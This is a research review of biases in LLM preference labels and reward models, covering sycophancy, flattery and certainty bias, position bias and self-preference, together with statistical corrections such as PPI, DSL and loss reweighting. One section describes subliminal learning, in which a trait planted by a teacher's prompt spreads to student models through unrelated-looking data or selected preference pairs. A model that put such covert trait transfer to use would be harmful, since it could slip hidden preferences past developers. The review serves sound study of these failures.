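An ideal reward model would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. DeBERTa's figures are not clear evidence of sycophancy, because it got 40% of these questions wrong when the user suggested the right answer, even though it had answered all of them correctly without help. Probably either many of its original answers were lucky guesses or any added text disrupts it. The AllenAI model is a much clearer case, because it almost always accepted a right suggestion and accepted a wrong one more than half the time.

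### Five surface features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five features of answers: flattery, length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both answers in a pair are rewrites, traces of the rewriting itself don't affect the comparison. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

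Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and jargon. The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A reward model trained on these judges' preference labels would probably learn to favour flattery, even if the labelling prompt were unbiased.

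Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The researchers conclude that reward models may exaggerate slight patterns in their training data.

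This is plausible for jargon, where a 4.4-point skew in the data accompanies a strong preference in the models. But the reward models started out as language models, and may have acquired some of these preferences before they were trained on any preference labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human, but the collection includes WildGuard, whose labels came mostly from GPT-4. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the pattern comes from people and how much from an LLM annotator. The study also doesn't vary a labelling prompt.

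Their remedy is better evidence that training pairs can change which features a reward model favors. They took pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did before this training, so the new pairs made them favor those two features too little.

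### Biases that survive correction

Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection in newer reward models. They tested models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a right answer and a wordier right answer. The old DeBERTa model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised the wordy answers and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer.

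All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Training a language model on such rewards would favour answers that sound certain, whether or not they are right.

The researchers also report a position bias in the reward model. When the question itself listed several options, the model's accuracy depended on where the right one stood in the list. A swap test measures a different bias, a judge's preference for the first or second answer. That preference can't have directly caused this one, since these reward models aren't shown the order in which the judge saw the answers.

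Their correction works on the model's internal state $\mathbf{h}$, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. They average the internal states for examples with a feature, subtract the average for examples without it, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$, which they remove:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

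Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes everything along that direction. This reduced the biases for length and doubt, and the bias for position in three of the models. For DeBERTa, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

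The method failed on sycophancy because removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to accept right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Agreeing with the user and recognising a correct answer are apparently too closely linked in these models for a single direction to separate them.

Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with the corrected rewards. They also didn't trace the biases to particular labels, so their results show what reward models favour but not whether those preferences came from prompt framing, an LLM judge's own biases or human data.

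Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models 493 survey questions about social and political opinions, turned their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall but ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. Prompting the models to reflect a particular group's views did not remove their leanings.

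One of the seven is UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues trained partly on GPT-4's labels. The similar rankings suggest that no single judge or labelling prompt explains the leanings. But the rankings may not reflect shared opinions. If a reward model spreads its scores almost evenly over the answers, it will look closest to the most divided groups and furthest from groups with firm views. Consistent with this, groups with more extreme political ideologies tended to match poorly.

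### Models that judge themselves or their relatives

A judge's preferences could matter more when the judge and the model being trained are the same. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smallest PaLM 2 model. Its labels matched people's choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and it usually picked the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Even so, raters preferred summaries from a same-sized model trained on its labels to the starting model's summaries 68% of the time. This was not significantly less than the 71% with the largest judge. Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders probably helped.

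In another version, the small model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. The reward was the average of the ten scores, weighted by their probabilities and then rescaled:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

For helpfulness, the judge was the exact model that training started from, and raters preferred the trained model to it 66% of the time. This design uses the scoring prompt at every training step, so any framing effect in the prompt directly affects the reward. Lee and colleagues used one scoring prompt per task and didn't test another.

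Gaebler and colleagues also had each model rank and grade the answers it would later train on. Both studies stop after one round, so neither shows whether a judge's bias grows when the trained model becomes the next judge. Taori and Hashimoto's result suggests it could, because their upper limit on accumulated bias no longer applies when no new human labels enter the data.

In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li and colleagues found that LLM judges favour student models trained on text from a related model, which can be the judge itself, a model derived from it or another model in the same family. This favouritism does not require any particular wording of the judge's prompt, so it is evidence of a fixed bias in the judge. It mainly distorts evaluations, but it would also affect preference labels if the judge compared answers from related models with answers from unrelated ones.

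Reward model scores also correlate weakly with how typical an answer is of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the rewards. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A developer could misread a reward model's preference for a familiar style as a difference in quality.

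### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a bias passes through data that seem unrelated to it. In a typical experiment, a teacher model is given a system prompt stating that it loves owls, and it then writes lists of random three-digit numbers. A student model trained on the numbers without the prompt becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

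This bears on framing because the bias starts in a prompt. But "You love owls" tells the model to have a preference, which is a much larger change than a harmless rewording, and the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from such prompts in only one of four models. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer works better when teacher and student have the same architecture. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) therefore uses Qwen 2.5 7B in both roles to test whether a judge's favourite animal can reach a student through the judge's choices between number lists. It also uses animals for which the judge had already shown a measurable preference. Both design decisions make transfer easier to detect, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary labelling.

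Preference data can carry a prompt's influence from one model to another. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues for selecting pairs from an existing preference dataset. The method uses a teacher model's probabilities to measure how much a system prompt raises the teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, then keeps the pairs with the largest increase. These pairs look unrelated to the prompt, yet every student model trained on them showed more of the behaviour the prompt describes than before training, and more than after training on randomly selected pairs. The effect also occurred when the student and teacher were different models.

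The prompt in this experiment affected only which pairs were kept, not their labels. The paper also proves a similar result for using the scores themselves as probabilistic labels, which is closer to what a judge with a slanted prompt would produce. But an ordinary labelling project would keep all its pairs, including the many on which the prompt had little effect or the opposite effect, so the signal would be much weaker.

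## Tests of ways to reduce or correct the errors

Voting over several prompts makes labels depend less on wording, but it doesn't remove errors that all the prompts share, so steadier labels aren't necessarily more accurate. Correcting shared errors requires outside information, which in practice means human labels.

### Voting across prompts

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu had the models label each question with several equivalent prompts and kept the most common label. When GPT-4o mini sorted questions by type, average agreement rose from about 71% between single prompts to nearly 90% between votes of five prompts and 95% between votes of ten. Accuracy with ten prompts was about 9% higher than with one, at ten times the cost. The 95% figure is somewhat inflated because Liu had only 20 prompts, so almost any two groups of ten shared some. Two researchers who each wrote their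 own ten prompts would probably agree less.

The effect of a majority vote on accuracy depends on how often the individual prompts mislabel a given text. The table shows the chance that the vote gives the wrong yes/no label if the prompts err independently.

| One prompt | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
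| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | Over 99.9% |

Taking a vote across prompt wordings makes errors more likely on texts that most of the wordings get wrong. Suppose that five rewordings of prompt B each have a 90% chance of wrongly flagging a forum post that quotes a slur and a 5% chance of missing a hateful post. The vote cuts the missed posts from about 50 to 1, but it raises the false alarms on the 1,000 posts quoting slurs from about 900 to 991. The estimated prevalence moves from 18.5% to 19.9%, further from the true 10%, although the labels are much more stable. Liu warns of this effect, calling it stubborn consistency.

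Split votes are still useful for choosing which labels a person should check, and Lu and Smith's consistency ensemble used them to pick labels to replace.

### Judging both orders

For position bias, the matching remedy is the one Lee and colleagues used, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders:

$$\bar{p}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{A preferred} \mid \text{A first}) + P(\text{A preferred} \mid \text{A second})\big]$$

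Averaging the results from both answer orders gives the same result whichever answer the dataset lists first, so neither answer gains from its position. However, it doubles the cost of labelling and leaves the margin between good and bad answers too small. Even so, removing a cue from the comparison is more dependable than telling the model to ignore it, since the warnings Kapetanovic and colleagues tried against anchoring only partly worked.

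Whether the second request is worth paying for depends on the judge. The 2026 LLM judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues hardly changed their verdicts after a swap, so averaging the two orders would help little. It could help more with the typed decision models, which are so cheap that judging both orders would still cost far less than judging one order with a typical LLM judge. Averaging does not correct a judge's bias against emotional language.

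Longer lists are harder to balance. GPT-4 ranked lists of seven answers for Nectar. Each list has 5,040 possible orders, so a developer can only try a few.

### Subtracting the error found in a human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a total. It has four steps:

1. The LLM labels all $N$ texts.
2. People label a random sample of $n$ of them.
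3. The researcher takes the difference between the human label $y_i$ and the LLM label $\hat{y}_i$ for each sampled text, and averages these differences.
4. The researcher adds the average difference to the LLM's estimate.

$$\hat{p}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

On the forum, prompt B reports a prevalence of 18.5%. In a random sample of 300 posts, it raises 27 false alarms and misses 1.5 hateful posts on average, so it overcounts by 25.5 posts, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting this gives 10%. Prompt A undercounts by 0.2 points, and its 9.8% also becomes 10%. On average, both corrected estimates are right, and the choice of prompt affects only how much they vary from sample to sample. If $m$ is the share of all posts that are missed hateful posts and $f$ the share that are false alarms, the standard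 error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m + f - (m-f)^2}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.1 points for prompt A and 1.7 for prompt B. The 300 human labels alone would also give a standard error of 1.7 points, so prompt B's 10,000 labels add no precision.

The formula gives the LLM labels full weight, which is too much for a poor annotator. A refinement called PPI++, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as power tuning, adjusts their contribution by a factor $\lambda$:

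$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} \hat{y}_i\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the human labels. The best values of $\lambda$ in the forum example are 0.79 for prompt A and 0.51 for prompt B.

| | Human labels alone | With prompt A | With prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
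| Standard error, full weight | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Standard error, best weight | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Human labels that would give the same precision alone | 300 | About 790 | About 530 |

Even prompt B's labels are useful when given the right weight. Running the LLM on more posts would hardly improve either estimate, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), by Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to regressions, which need a value for each text. Baumann and colleagues explain that it replaces the labels with corrected values. In its simplest form, the value for text $i$ is

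$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. With 300 of 10,000 posts, $\pi_i$ is 3%. A sampled false alarm gets the value $1 - 33.3 = -32.3$, a sampled miss gets 33.3, and every other post keeps its LLM label. The values make no sense for single posts, but their averages are right, including the averages within groups.

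The probability of selection for human labelling can differ between texts, as long as the researcher knows each probability and none is zero. Confidence-driven inference (CDI), by Gligorić and colleagues, varies these probabilities so that people mainly label texts that the LLM has probably mislabelled. A small model predicts the LLM's errors from the LLM's labels and stated confidence, and the correction accounts for the unequal chances of selection. Like PPI++, CDI tunes the weight given to the LLM labels.

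In the earlier example of the two forum sections, more false alarms in politics created a false gap of 3.6 points between politics and sport. With 150 human labels from each section, the corrected gap is zero on average, but its standard error rises from 0.66 to about 2.5 points. The researcher would be much less likely to report a false difference, but would usually miss a real one of 3 points.

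### A comparison of 21 techniques

Baumann and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 2,361 hypotheses. They chose texts for humans to label at random, by low LLM confidence, or by predicted LLM error. They used the human labels alone, mixed them with uncorrected LLM labels, or applied DSL or CDI. For techniques that involve an LLM, they also varied how they chose the model, which made 21 techniques in all. Each used 25 to 1,000 human labels.

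Mixing human labels with LLM labels without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. CDI reduced it to the 5% that the significance test allows, with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it substantially. But corrected analyses missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than analyses of uncorrected mixtures.

Analyses that used only 100 human labels had a false positive rate of about 10%, but this is weak evidence of their reliability because an analysis with so little data rarely finds any difference, real or not. The evidence for using 1,000 human labels alone is more convincing, since they cut the overall risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, which no technique with LLM labels could match on average. They also produced the fewest false positives for any given rate of missed or reversed differences.

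This is surprising, since adding LLM labels with the best weight should never make an estimate less precise than human labels alone would. But that is only true if the researcher knows the best weight, and a few hundred labels give only a rough estimate of it. The test also favours human labels, because Baumann and colleagues included tasks where the human sample made up as much as 70% of the texts. In a dataset of 2,000 texts, 1,000 human labels are half the labels that define the right answer. A researcher who labels 1,000 posts out of a million would not have this advantage, so the ranking may not hold for very large collections.

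Adding labels from a strong LLM lowered the overall risk when only a few human labels were available. Choosing the model that did best on the human-labeled sample lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

Baumann and colleagues suggest choosing a method according to which error would do more harm. For a claim of a new discovery, they recommend human labels alone or CDI. If missing a real effect would be worse, as in a replication, they recommend the uncorrected mixture. They also advise researchers to choose their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried. This is still necessary with a correction, because a researcher who runs 20 prompts and reports the most convenient corrected estimate is still choosing among estimates that vary by chance.

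### Texts with no single right label

PPI, DSL and CDI all move the LLM's estimate towards the human labels, whether or not those labels are accurate. Kern and colleagues found that the screen layout affected how often crowd workers applied the hate speech label, so correcting an LLM's estimate with labels from one layout would give a different estimate from correcting it with labels from another.

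In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean propose using disagreements between LLMs to improve the codebook. People first label a small random sample, discuss the difficult cases and revise the rules. Several LLMs then label more texts with the revised codebook, and people read the texts on which the LLMs disagree, because these are the most likely to expose a gap in the rules. The researchers repeat this until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements. They leave out any LLM that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may only mean that it follows instructions badly.

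Some texts will remain ambiguous. For these, the researchers report a range that doesn't depend on choosing a label. Let $A_i$ be 1 if text $i$ is ambiguous and 0 if not. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as harmless, and the upper bound counts every one as hateful:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\,\hat{y}_i \;\le\; \text{share hateful} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)\,\hat{y}_i + A_i\big]$$

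If 600 of the forum's 10,000 posts are ambiguous and 800 of the others are hateful, the share of hateful posts is between 8% and 14%. So that people don't have to judge every post for ambiguity, the researchers use disagreement between LLMs as a first guess, have people assess a random sample, and correct the guess with the same formula that DSL uses.

The range is as wide as the share of ambiguous texts, so it can become too wide to be useful. In the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, the agreement rates imply that the three coders split on about 28% of the texts on average, from 2% in one study to 70% in another. If every split counted as true ambiguity, the average range would be about 28 points wide, but some of the splits were surely slips or cases that a better codebook would settle. The range is even wider for comparisons between groups. If it is 8% to 14% in each of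 the forum's two sections, the gap between them could be anything from −6 to +6 points.

The basic version of the bounds also assumes that the labels on unambiguous texts are right, although an extension relaxes this. If every LLM confidently but wrongly flags posts that quote a slur, their labels will agree, and only the human sample could reveal the mistake.

### Correcting the training loss

A student model learns from individual labels, and a developer can't use a corrected total to identify which of prompt B's 1,850 flagged posts are the 900 false alarms. Clearer codebooks, votes and averages over both orders improve or steady the label on each text, so developers can use them directly for training data. Gaebler and colleagues' rubric instead limits which features the reward can depend on.

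Developers can also apply the subtraction to the training loss, the penalty that training minimises. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimisation. If $\ell(z)$ is the loss on a pair of answers with preference label $z$, and $\hat{z}$ is the AI label, their corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} \ell(\hat{z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat{z}_i) - \ell(z_i)\big]$$

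The second sum measures how much the AI labels distort the loss on pairs that people have also labelled. The weights $w_i$ adjust for the answers in the human data having come from a different model. The remaining error from having few human labels grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels differ. An LLM that agrees more with people therefore needs fewer human labels to correct it.

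In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the trusted labels at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the correct label for a random 20% of the pairs. In another experiment, they used labels from a small Qwen model and treated a larger one's labels as correct. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won. The last column shows what share of the gap between the two outer results the correction closed.

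| Task | AI labels | Uncorrected | Corrected | All labels correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92% |
| Dialogue | Small Qwen model | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60% |

The correction helped every time, but it helped least with errors from a real model, the small Qwen model, although that model mislabeled about as many pairs (38%) as the random flips did. This comparison is rough because the two dialogue experiments used different answers. Still, random flips are a poor imitation of framing errors because they don't depend on any feature of the answers.

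Xia and colleagues also left out a model trained only on the trusted 20% of labels, the baseline that did well for Baumann and colleagues. Without it, readers can't tell from the table how much the AI labels contributed. Their results for a second method, which generates new answers during training, suggest that the trusted labels matter a lot. On summaries, the method closed 29% of the gap, and 60% when they gave the trusted labels extra weight.

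*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports results that match or exceed those from training entirely on human labels.

An unbiased correction has a price that more AI labels can't reduce. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that the variance of the training signal stays above $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the variation in the human-labelled signal that the AI labels can't predict. Their method accepts a little bias in return for less noise. It multiplies the human correction by a weight between 0 and 1, whose best value is approximately

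$$a^{*} = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the AI labels' bias. The same formula works for the forum's prevalence, where it gives 0.98 for prompt B and 0.03 for prompt A. The researcher should correct prompt B's estimate almost fully and leave prompt A's nearly alone. The difficulty is that nobody knows $B$ in advance, and 300 human labels would measure prompt A's bias of 0.2 points with a standard error of 1.1 points.

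ABC-Align adjusts its weights during training. In tests on reward models and on language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it did better than earlier corrections when human labels were scarce. One of the largest tests used UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, so that test probably doesn't show how well the method recovers human preferences.

### Correcting labels one kind at a time

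The methods of Xia and Frankel and their colleagues correct the loss on average over all examples. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, instead estimate a false alarm rate $a$ and a false benign rate $b$ for each example. Their reward model learns from yes/no labels on single answers, so the method carries over directly to the forum. A model predicts the two rates, and training adjusts it until the labels it recovers match a few trusted labels on similar texts. If $\ell_1$ is the loss for calling a post hateful and $\ell_0$ the loss for calling it harmless, a flagged post and an unflagged post then contribute

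$$\frac{(1-a)\,\ell_1 - b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_0 - a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

Prompt B flags 900 of the 1,000 harmless posts that quote slurs. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, each flagged post contributes $2\ell_1 - \ell_0$ and each unflagged post $19\ell_0 - 18\ell_1$. Summed over all 1,000 posts, the $\ell_1$ terms cancel, leaving $1{,}000\,\ell_0$. The student therefore learns that all these posts are harmless, which a vote could not have achieved.

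However, the result depends on very accurate estimates of the error rates. If the estimate of $a$ is 0.88 instead of 0.9, the student learns that 29% of the group is hateful. A random sample of 300 human labels would include only about 30 posts that quote slurs, so the estimate of $a$ would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. Pan and colleagues report that the method produces better reward models than earlier methods, but it requires $a + b$ to be below 1, and an annotator that is wrong about most of a group is close to that limit.

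More human labels from the affected group would help, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a way to collect them. Human annotators label some preference pairs under a strict protocol, and LLMs label many more, guided by those human labels. The developers train a reward model on the LLM labels, test it on the human ones, and look for new pairs that resemble those where its predictions were wrong or uncertain. They repeat the process, then use the resulting reward model and another trained only on verified human data to select pairs from a much larger collection. The search can miss a bias if the human-labelled pairs contain no examples of it, because a reward model that has learned the bias thoroughly will make those mistakes with high confidence.
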